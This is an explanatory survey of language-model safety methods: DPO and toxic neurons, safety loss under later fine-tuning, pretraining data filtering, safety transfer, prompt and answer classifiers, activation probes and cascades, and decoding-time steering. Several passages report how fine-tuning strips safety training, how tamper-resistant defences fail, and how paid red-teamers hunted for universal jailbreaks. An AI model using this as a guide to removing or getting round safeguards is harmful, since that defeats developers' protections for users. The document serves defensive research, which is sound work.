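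The DPO dataset had 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2's ordinary continuation was preferred and a continuation steered towards toxicity was rejected. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average Perspective API score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

DPO had hardly changed the weights, and the toxic neurons could still add the same vectors. Small changes across many earlier neurons had shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons responded less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic directions without erasing them. To test this, they multiplied the $k_i$ of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458 and perplexity stayed the same.

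Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced only 24% of DPO's benefit in GPT-2 and 2.5% to 16.5% in the other models. It should have reproduced most of the benefit if weaker activation of toxic neurons were the main cause. DPO had changed the activations of all the feed-forward neurons a little. Slightly more than half now contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, with a small net reduction.

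So the 2024 explanation's focus on a few toxic neurons is poorly supported, particularly in larger models. But there is good evidence for its claim that DPO leaves the toxic directions in place, since Yang and colleagues also found that the neurons' output vectors barely changed.

Their results also suggest that a component can imitate DPO. When they edited activations without training the model, Llama 3.1 8B reached the same toxicity score at one setting as it did with DPO (0.241), and its perplexity was lower. However, its continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the originals, scoring 0.196 compared with 0.221 for DPO and 0.225 for the unchanged model.

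### Loss of safety under later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own work, and this can weaken the effect of its safety training even if the new data are harmless. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained models on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The model pretrained on ordinary web text then gave harmful answers to 38.8% of harmful requests.

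Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, ran a similar test on SmolLM2, a public model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its attack success rate was 2.6% after safety training and rose to 14.2% after one pass through GSM8K. Both teams used the same four benchmarks and found an increase, but their figures were very different, so the size of the effect depends on the details of training.

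Someone who wants to remove a model's safety training can do so by fine-tuning it further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that even methods designed to resist tampering consistently fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A plausible reason, based on the findings about direct preference optimisation (DPO), is that safety training makes small changes throughout the network without removing the source of the harmful behaviour, so further small changes can cancel them.

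### Building safety in during pretraining

If safety added at the end of training is easy to lose, developers can try adding it earlier. Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the training data, gave them all the same safety fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. From the third row of the table on, each row adds one kind of data to the row above.

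| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K |
|---|---:|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten documents with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + warning tokens | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the result worse. According to Maini and colleagues, this is because a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. The warning tokens also had to be there from the beginning. When the team introduced them only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%.

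Studies disagree about whether this training reduces ordinary performance. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard benchmarks. Shang and colleagues tested the released model, SafeLM, and found an average accuracy of 27.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2 after the same safety training. SafeLM scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and solved 5.3% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 31.8% for SmolLM2. Maini and colleagues compared SafeLM with a model they had pretrained themselves, so some of the gap with SmolLM2 may come from other differences in training. But a model this weak is of little practical use, and it may give fewer harmful answers simply because it gives fewer competent ones.

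### Models with published weights

Users of a model with published weights can leave out a filter, so lasting protection has to be in the weights and survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed training documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They wanted the model to have no dangerous knowledge that fine-tuning could recover.

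Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. A small classifier then selects which of the others to remove. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version left out the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

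The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on WMDP-Bio. Its multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves but measure knowledge close to the dangerous kind. The original test is easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team found no loss in unrelated abilities.

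To test resistance to tampering, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens about the missing topics, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the post-training defence used for comparison.

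A determined attacker could fine-tune for more than 10,000 steps at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good data to be harder, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's activations on harmful topics, prevented this. But no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the dangerous information in the prompt.

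Filtering worked here, but it made a model less safe in the table above. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because one experiment targeted knowledge and the other targeted behaviour. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them can't produce it. Toxicity and willingness to help with a crime require no precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up from almost any large collection of text. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both results. If it is correct, developers would filter out dangerous facts and rely on rewritten text, refusals and post-training to shape behaviour.

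Pretraining is too slow a way to respond to a newly discovered harm. O'Brien and colleagues' filter took a day and a half to run on 80 H100 processors, and the developer then has to train a new model from scratch. Post-training is quicker, but the developer still has to retest the model broadly. Neither method changes copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could respond to the Fable 5 jailbreak with a new classifier only because it ran the model on its own servers.

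### Transferring pretrained safety to another model

Shang and colleagues asked whether one safety-pretrained model could pass its safety on, so that other developers would not have to repeat the pretraining. They used SafeLM as the teacher and ordinary models as students. The student writes an answer to a prompt from the safety data. At each token, the method compares the student's probabilities $p_t$ with the teacher's probabilities $q_t$ for the same position, and adjusts the student to reduce

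$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \parallel q_t) = \sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose an answer can begin only with "Start" or "I". If the student gives them 80% and 20% and the teacher 10% and 90%, the first token contributes 1.36. When the student has moved to 30% and 70%, it contributes 0.15. For the real loss, the team gave this term a weight of 0.7 and ordinary supervised fine-tuning a weight of 0.3, to preserve the student's general abilities.

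The students generate the answers, so the teacher corrects their own mistakes. In *off-policy* training, the teacher generates the answers instead. The table shows averages over four safety benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model and training | Attack success before | Attack success after | General accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
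| SafeLM 1.7B (teacher, after safety training) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, off-policy transfer | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, transfer on its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety training only | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, transfer on its own answers | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, safety training only | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
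| Llama 3 8B, transfer on its own answers | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

SmolLM2 kept its general abilities and lost much less safety during fine-tuning than it did with ordinary safety training or off-policy transfer. Off-policy transfer had looked just as safe before the fine-tuning, so a developer who tested the model only at that stage would have missed the difference.

The benefit was smaller for the Llama models, which split text into tokens differently from the teacher, so the method has to match up stretches of text before it can compare probabilities. On JailbreakBench, one of the four safety benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter student did slightly worse than the model with ordinary safety training, at 18% compared with 15%.

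The protection also depends on the fine-tuning data being mostly harmless. In a separate test, Shang and colleagues replaced part of GSM8K with harmful questions and answers. With 10% harmful data, the attack success rate was 51.0% for the SmolLM2 student and 57.4% for ordinary safety training. With 20% or more, the two rates were about the same, whereas SafeLM's rate was still only 23.2% at 20%. Transfer therefore helps against accidental loss of safety but gives little protection against deliberate attempts to remove it.

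Shang and colleagues also used one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models as a teacher, to make Zephyr-7B forget the biology in WMDP. Zephyr's accuracy on the questions fell to 31.3% and rose only to 32.0% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. A standard method for removing knowledge after training lowered accuracy to 28.1%, but fine-tuning raised it back to 36.3%. Using the filtered teacher reduced Zephyr's general ability more, leaving an average accuracy of 51.4% compared with 56.9% for the standard method.

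### Reactivating weakened safety mechanisms

Safety training can survive in the weights even when a model no longer behaves safely. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied models that developers had trained further for step-by-step reasoning. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests in JailbreakBench. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt reduced this to 23%, though accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92% to 81%.

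The team suspected that the reasoning training had masked the safety mechanisms. They removed weights that mattered for reasoning problems but not for safe answers. This made the models clearly safer, whereas removing 20% of the neurons at random made no difference.

Their repair method, SafeReAct, trains LoRA adapters at every fifth layer with two aims. The first is to make activations on harmful prompts resemble those of this pruned model when it also gets a reminder to be safe. The second is to keep activations on reasoning problems unchanged. Only the first aim counts at the start of training, but both have equal weight by the end. The method needs harmful prompts but no example answers, and 300 training steps on one A100 processor were enough.

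| Model | Harmful answers on JailbreakBench | Accuracy in its own field |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% → 0% | 88% → 87% (GSM8K) |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% → 1% | 92% → 91% (GSM8K) |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% → 0% | 93% → 91% (GSM8K) |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% → 0% | 94% → 94% (GSM8K) |
| Llama 3 8B UltraMedical | 66% → 6% | 77% → 74% (MedQA) |

By comparison, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on SafeChain, a set of about 50,000 harmful prompts with safe, reasoned answers, left 8% of its answers harmful and cut its GSM8K accuracy to 71%. SafeReAct's adapters are small enough to store separately, so a developer could use the repair as a removable component.

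The near-zero rates probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues chose how much to prune by checking results on JailbreakBench, and they used data built from a second benchmark, AdvBench, to decide which weights to spare. On XSTest, a third benchmark that they used for neither choice, the harmful rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 27% to 5%. They did not report whether the repaired models stay safe after another round of fine-tuning, the test Shang and colleagues used to expose the weakness of off-policy transfer.

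## Building a filter for prompts and answers

To build a filter for prompts or answers, a developer writes a policy, gathers examples of text that complies with it and text that violates it, trains a classifier on them, picks a threshold and decides what should happen to flagged text. The classifier can be an ordinary small language model. Most of the difficulty is in gathering the examples and picking the threshold.

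### Writing the policy

The policy describes in plain language what the filter should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) calls it a constitution and includes harmless topics as well as harmful ones. For one of the paper's filters, which targets chemical weapons, the harmful topics include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless topics include household chemicals and school chemistry. They also include crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as Ponzi schemes and fake IDs, because this filter should leave those to other safeguards.

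The harmless half helps the filter catch harm. Including the training examples generated from it improved robustness to attacks by over 40% compared with leaving them out. A filter that confuses school chemistry with weapons needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms down, so it misses more real cases.

A filter's policy also determines which of the three kinds of harm it can reduce. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes two guard models with public weights that check prompts for requests for harmful help. An insult aimed at the chatbot is not such a request, so these guards score it near zero. A developer who wants to reduce toxic conversation needs a different policy and different examples.

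### Generating examples on both sides of the line

HaloGuard's policy consists of 46 files, 29 on harmful topics and 17 on harmless ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with legitimate uses and the legitimate uses that a classifier would most easily mistake for it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation and fire science teaching.

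A language model writes pairs of prompts from these entries. Both prompts in a pair share a topic and much of their vocabulary, but only one has a harmful purpose. An invented pair for embezzlement is "How can I hide payments to myself in the expense accounts?" and "How do auditors find hidden payments in the expense accounts?" A classifier that relies only on vocabulary gets one of the two wrong, so training pushes it to classify prompts by their purpose.

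The full collection has about 1.26 million records. Harmful prompts make up 35%, near misses like the auditor's question 48%, and ordinary harmless prompts 17%. The last group keeps the guard from flagging everyday prompts because of an angry tone or unusual formatting.

Synthetic data can teach a classifier misleading patterns that are easy to overlook. An early version of HaloGuard's data contained translations of harmful prompts only, so the guard learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The team now translates both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair, though the guards still raise many false alarms in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. Generated prompts also tend to be cleaner than real ones, so the team has the language model imitate the length and tone of real prompts. The team also keeps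 each pair, with all its variants and translations, entirely in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the classifier could score well on the test because it had seen the same topics in training.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built guards for two applications at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The harmless training examples were real queries, but a language model had written all the unsafe ones, so a classifier could score well in training by recognising machine-written text. To make this harder, they had a second model guess which queries were real and explain its guesses. A third model then used the explanations to rewrite the first model's instructions, and they repeated the cycle.

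The team tested the resulting guards on real queries that people had labelled, and reported macro F1 scores. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of flags that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of harmful items that the guard catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. On attempts to override an application's instructions, a guard trained on data from the full cycle had a macro F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for one trained on data the generator produced in a single pass. On off-topic queries, the scores were 0.66 and 0.45.

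Near misses are useful only if their labels are clear. Sharma and colleagues used a model to generate attacks and harmless counterparts as extra training data. They dropped this data for the chemical weapons filter because the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the boundary unclear. HaloGuard's pipeline checks for this problem and rejects or rewrites any "harmless" prompt that drifts towards practical instructions for harm.

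### Fixed categories and policies read at run time

A developer may not need to train a filter. Meta's Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, are ready-made language models that sort text into a fixed list of risk categories. Open guard models usually have about 9 to 14 categories. Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label for text that falls between safe and unsafe, so the developer can decide how strictly to treat it.

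OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input along with the text to judge. The developer can change the rules by editing a document, whereas a guard with fixed categories has to be retrained if the rules no longer fit. Retraining can take fairly little compute. The smaller HaloGuard model was trained in 8 hours on two H100 processors, but someone has to generate and check the new examples first.

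The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, that *HaloGuard 1.0* reports for several guards with fixed policies. The average covers seven benchmarks, and the table includes four of them.

| Guard | Parameters | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | Average of seven |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 73.5 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 66.5 | 90.8 | 65.1 | 87.7 | 84.7 |
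| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 68.8 | 91.4 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.7 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 90.9 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 87.4 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 92.1 |

Size matters less than training data here. The comparison somewhat favours HaloGuard, though, because its developers modelled their own prompts on the training portions of Aegis, ToxicChat and WildGuard, so the guard had seen text similar to the test items. This can't fully explain its results, since HaloGuard loses to Qwen3Guard on Aegis and wins by a wide margin on OpenAI Moderation, which is not among those sources.

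The smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of the harmful prompts. Its developers reviewed many of the errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts with wrong labels, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Correcting those labels lowers the false negative rate to 3.1%. Some of the labels do look wrong, but the reviewers judged them by HaloGuard's own policy and checked only items where the model disagreed with the benchmark. Where the model and the label were both wrong, the model's answer still counted as correct, so 3.1% is probably too low.

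Two experiments compare trained classifiers with general models that read a policy at run time. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions, in one version with 32 examples. Classifiers they trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. Training worked best from a Haiku model that had only been pretrained, and worse from one that already had safety training, perhaps because that model had learned a broader idea of harm than the policy's.

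Lakara and colleagues compared their guard, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, with a prompted GPT-5.2. The small guard scored 0.92 against 0.73 on attempts to override instructions, and 0.66 against 0.45 on off-topic queries. The off-topic result is less impressive than it looks, because the trained guard was right on 76% of the 200 test queries, and a guard that let everything through would have been right on 77%, since 154 of them were on topic. The trained guard caught some off-topic queries, but its false alarms offset that gain.

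Neither experiment included a model trained specifically to apply written policies, so we can't tell from them how gpt-oss-safeguard would compare. They do suggest that a developer with a stable policy and enough traffic should train a small classifier. If the policy still changes every week, a guard that reads it at run time is more convenient, even if it makes more mistakes.

### Judging an answer together with its prompt

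The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The answer classifier, which was not given the prompt, estimated after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, so the system could stop the model mid-sentence.

Many answers can't be judged without the prompt. For example, "The second one, because nobody checks it" is harmless if the user asked which door to use for a surprise party, but harmful if they asked about embezzlement. A classifier that reads only the answer $y$ estimates $p(\text{harm} \mid y)$, so it has to give both cases the same score. A classifier that also reads the prompt $x$ estimates $p(\text{harm} \mid x, y)$ and can tell them apart. The prompt should also help it recognize harmless answers, such as one that names dangerous chemicals because the user asked how to store cleaning products safely.

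*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and then follows the answer as the model writes it. This was the existing prompt classifier, now reading the answer as well, without special training for the new task. In the paper's tests, people found serious weaknesses at less than half the previous rate, and the share of production traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. However, the exchange classifier used 50% more computing power than the previous pair, because a larger classifier now had to read every answer.

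### A linear probe on the activations

A probe is a much cheaper way to follow the whole exchange. Let $\psi_t$ be the base model's activations at token $t$, with the activations of all layers joined into one long list. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b$$

A large positive $z_t$ indicates harm. This value jumps around from token to token, and in a long answer a single jump could trigger a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average it over the last $M$ tokens and turn the average into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

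$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t)$$

A window of about $M = 16$ tokens worked best. Suppose that 15 tokens have a score of −2 and one has a score of 8. The token with a score of 8 would give a probability of harm above 99.9% on its own, but the average over the window is −1.375, which gives 20%. If all 16 tokens have a score of 1, the average is 1 and the probability is 73%, so moderate but steady evidence counts for more than one spike. In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

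Training the probe raises another problem. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If two exchanges share the same opening and only one of them turns harmful, an ordinary loss function pushes the probe towards 50% throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet. The team solved this by weighting each token's loss $\ell_t$ according to the probe's own score:

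$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_{s}/\tau}}$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight of token $t$, unrelated to the probe's weights $w$, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the token weights are. With $\tau = 1$, which the team used, a token with a smoothed score of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3. This weighting barely penalizes the probe for scoring the harmless opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the share of successful attacks, and the two together worked better than either alone.

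For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. On roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, the probe did almost as well as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two worked best, apparently because they make different mistakes. The team chose the weights for the average using the same exchanges as for the comparison, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

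The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. It can also fail on inputs much longer than its training examples. Both are good reasons to use it as a first check and let something else make the final decision.

### The cost of a cascade

Fable's two-stage check, with a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one, is a *cascade*. The first stage can afford many false alarms, since the second stage will correct most of them. Cunningham and colleagues first built one from two language models. Stage one cost about a third as much to run as stage two and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running stage two on everything would cost 1, the average cost is

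$$0.333 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.433$$

and stage one accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77% of it, as the team reports. Making the second stage cheaper would therefore save little. The obvious target was the first stage, because it runs on everything.

The team replaced it with the probe, which costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5% of the traffic. By the same calculation the average cost is 0.055, or 7.9 times less, close to the reported factor of 8. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score combines both classifiers:

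$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the team's own rebuilt version of the first generation.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (rebuilt) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
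| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The often-quoted 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the rebuilt first generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Newer models and faster software account for part of this. In the first cascade, updating the large classifier alone cut compute threefold.

Sharma and colleagues put the overhead of the original first generation at 23.7% of the compute needed to run the base model. If the rebuilt version used about the same amount, the cascade with the probe would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two generations protected different base models and the original figure depends on the long prompts in Anthropic's traffic, which averaged about 19,000 tokens.

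### Setting the threshold

Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds by setting limits on false positives, then looking for the settings that caught the most attacks within them. On conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, the filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate for multi-turn exchanges. For single prompts, the limit was 5%. They also allowed an increase of up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that often provoke refusals.

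HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each combination of verdict and category, so a developer can make it stricter about biological weapons than about medical advice. It can split long inputs into overlapping windows and flag the whole input if any window looks unsafe. With a false positive rate of 4.3% per window, four independent windows would produce a false alarm 16% of the time. The real figure should be lower because overlapping windows are not independent, but a threshold that works for short prompts may still be too strict for long documents.

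As with Fable, some users are affected more than average. The first generation raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. It blocked another 3.4% of chemistry-related conversations from WildChat and wrongly flagged 26% of difficult chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers that stopped attacks equally well made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem seems to be that a small model doesn't understand advanced chemistry.

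### How many flags are correct

In the earlier example with 1% harmful prompts, most flags were mistakes. If a hypothetical service has 10 million exchanges, of which only 1,000 are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones correctly flags 950.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
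| 0.38% | 950 | about 38,000 | 2.4% |

The filter catches the same amount of harm in both cases, but a reviewer would find one harmful exchange in every six flags in the first and one in about 41 in the second.

The two rates in the table come from Anthropic's published refusal figures, which are not exactly false positive rates. The 0.05% for the second generation is the share of all production traffic that the system flagged, including any exchanges that really were harmful. If the invented service flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, it would raise 5,000 flags, and the 950 correct ones would make up 19%. Treating the 0.05% as a false positive rate gives a similar result because harmful exchanges are so rare in this example. During a wave of attacks, many flags could be correct, and treating the flag rate as a false positive rate would make the filter look worse than it is. The 0.38% is an increase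 over a model that already refused some requests, so it excludes that model's own mistaken refusals.

Comparing 0.38% with 0.05% also exaggerates the progress between the two generations. In Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements, the rebuilt first generation refused 0.073%. The cascade with the probe refused less than that, but slightly more than the cascade without the probe.

### Deciding what a flag triggers

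HaloGuard returns a verdict, a category and a confidence score, and the developer decides how the application responds. The developer might block a prompt that the guard confidently labels as cyber abuse, and send an uncertain case of medical advice to a larger model or a human reviewer. Anthropic's Fable models pass many flagged requests to a less capable model, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged can still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one. When only one flag in six is correct, automatic punishments such as closing the account would mostly affect innocent people.

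A filter that stops an answer in mid-sentence may act too late if the dangerous part has already reached the user. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to attack prompts and found that in 117 of them, or about 1.2%, the text before the stop already contained harmful information. An error in the software around the classifier caused a similar problem while outsiders were testing an early prototype. The classifier worked correctly, but users received up to 128 more tokens after it flagged an answer. Developers therefore have to test the complete system as well as the classifier's scores.

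A developer can also run a new filter at first without letting it block anything. Anthropic tested the cascade with the probe this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, and recorded what the system would have refused. The 0.05% comes from this test. Such a trial gives the developer a realistic flag rate before the filter affects any users, but it can't show how many harmful exchanges the filter missed.

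### Attempts to break the classifiers

Anthropic paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, to look for a *universal* jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the classifiers on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted an approach that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

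That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have offered it to customers. The 0.38-point increase came from a later version with a narrower policy, which the team tested only with automated attacks. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the base model's own safety training.

The team also replayed a sample of the human attacks against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training lowered this only to 14%, while a prompt classifier lowered it to 2% and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The testers had softened many of these attacks to get past the classifiers, which probably explains why even the unprotected model rarely gave a harmful answer.

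For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and counted an attack as high-risk if it produced detailed answers to more than five of them. An answer again counted as detailed if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (rebuilt) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
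| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the counts are very small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate classifiers, a result at least this favourable would still occur about a quarter of the time. The test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, the company replaced four of the eight questions and offered higher rewards, and the base models differed. The table supports the claim that the system using the least compute is about as hard to break as those using more, but it is weak evidence that this system is harder to break.

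Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the cascade with the probe in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty programme didn't produce one for the cascade of two language models either, but expert testers outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

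## Changing word probabilities during generation

A developer who can read the base model's logits can adjust the probability of each possible next token before the program draws one, without changing the weights. This allows earlier intervention than a filter, which can only accept or reject text. Researchers worked out the basic techniques between 2019 and 2021, mostly on versions of GPT-2, which only continue text and have had no safety training.

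### Steering with a toxicity classifier

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached a small classifier to GPT-2. Their method, PPLM, first has the classifier estimate the probability $p(a \mid H)$ that the text has a desired attribute $a$, such as being non-toxic. Here $H$ stands for the stored activations of the text so far. The program then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to $H$ would raise this probability fastest, and moves $H$ that way:

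$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of each move, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the length of the gradient affects that size. After 3 to 10 moves, the model computes new logits from the altered activations. The procedure then repeats for the next token.

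Without further precautions, this soon produces nonsense that satisfies the classifier. PPLM therefore penalises probabilities that differ greatly from the original ones and draws the next token from a blend of the new and old distributions.

The share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6% with strings that attackers had optimised to provoke racist text. With ordinary prompts that named a group, the share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

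PPLM is also very slow. With the largest GPT-2, it needed 3.1 seconds per token instead of 0.06, according to Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*. Their own method replaces the gradients with a second, smaller language model, trained on comments that each start with a label, "toxic" or "non-toxic". This *class-conditional* model gives every possible next token one probability under the non-toxic label $c$ and another under the toxic label $\bar c$. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text is non-toxic:

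$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c) + P(\bar c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar c)}$$

GeDi raises this number to a power $\omega$ and multiplies the base model's probability for the token by the result. The full method also adjusts for the length of the text and discards some low-scoring tokens. Suppose both labels are equally likely so far, and a token has a probability of 2% under the non-toxic label and 8% under the toxic one. The formula gives 20%, so with $\omega = 2$ GeDi multiplies the token's probability by 0.04. For a token that is equally likely under both labels, it multiplies the probability by 0.25.

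An ordinary classifier would have to read the text again for each of the 20,000 or more tokens in the vocabulary, while GeDi needs only two passes through the small model and took 0.095 seconds per token. Human raters scored 100 samples from each system. Average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and ratings of linguistic quality rose slightly.

### Using the model's own reaction to a harmful description

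Self-debiasing needs neither a classifier nor training data. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, run the model on the prompt twice, once unchanged and once after a sentence announcing that the following text contains, for example, rude or disrespectful language. Toxic words should become more likely the second time. For each word $w$, the method computes

$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid \text{prompt}) - p(w \mid \text{description, prompt})$$

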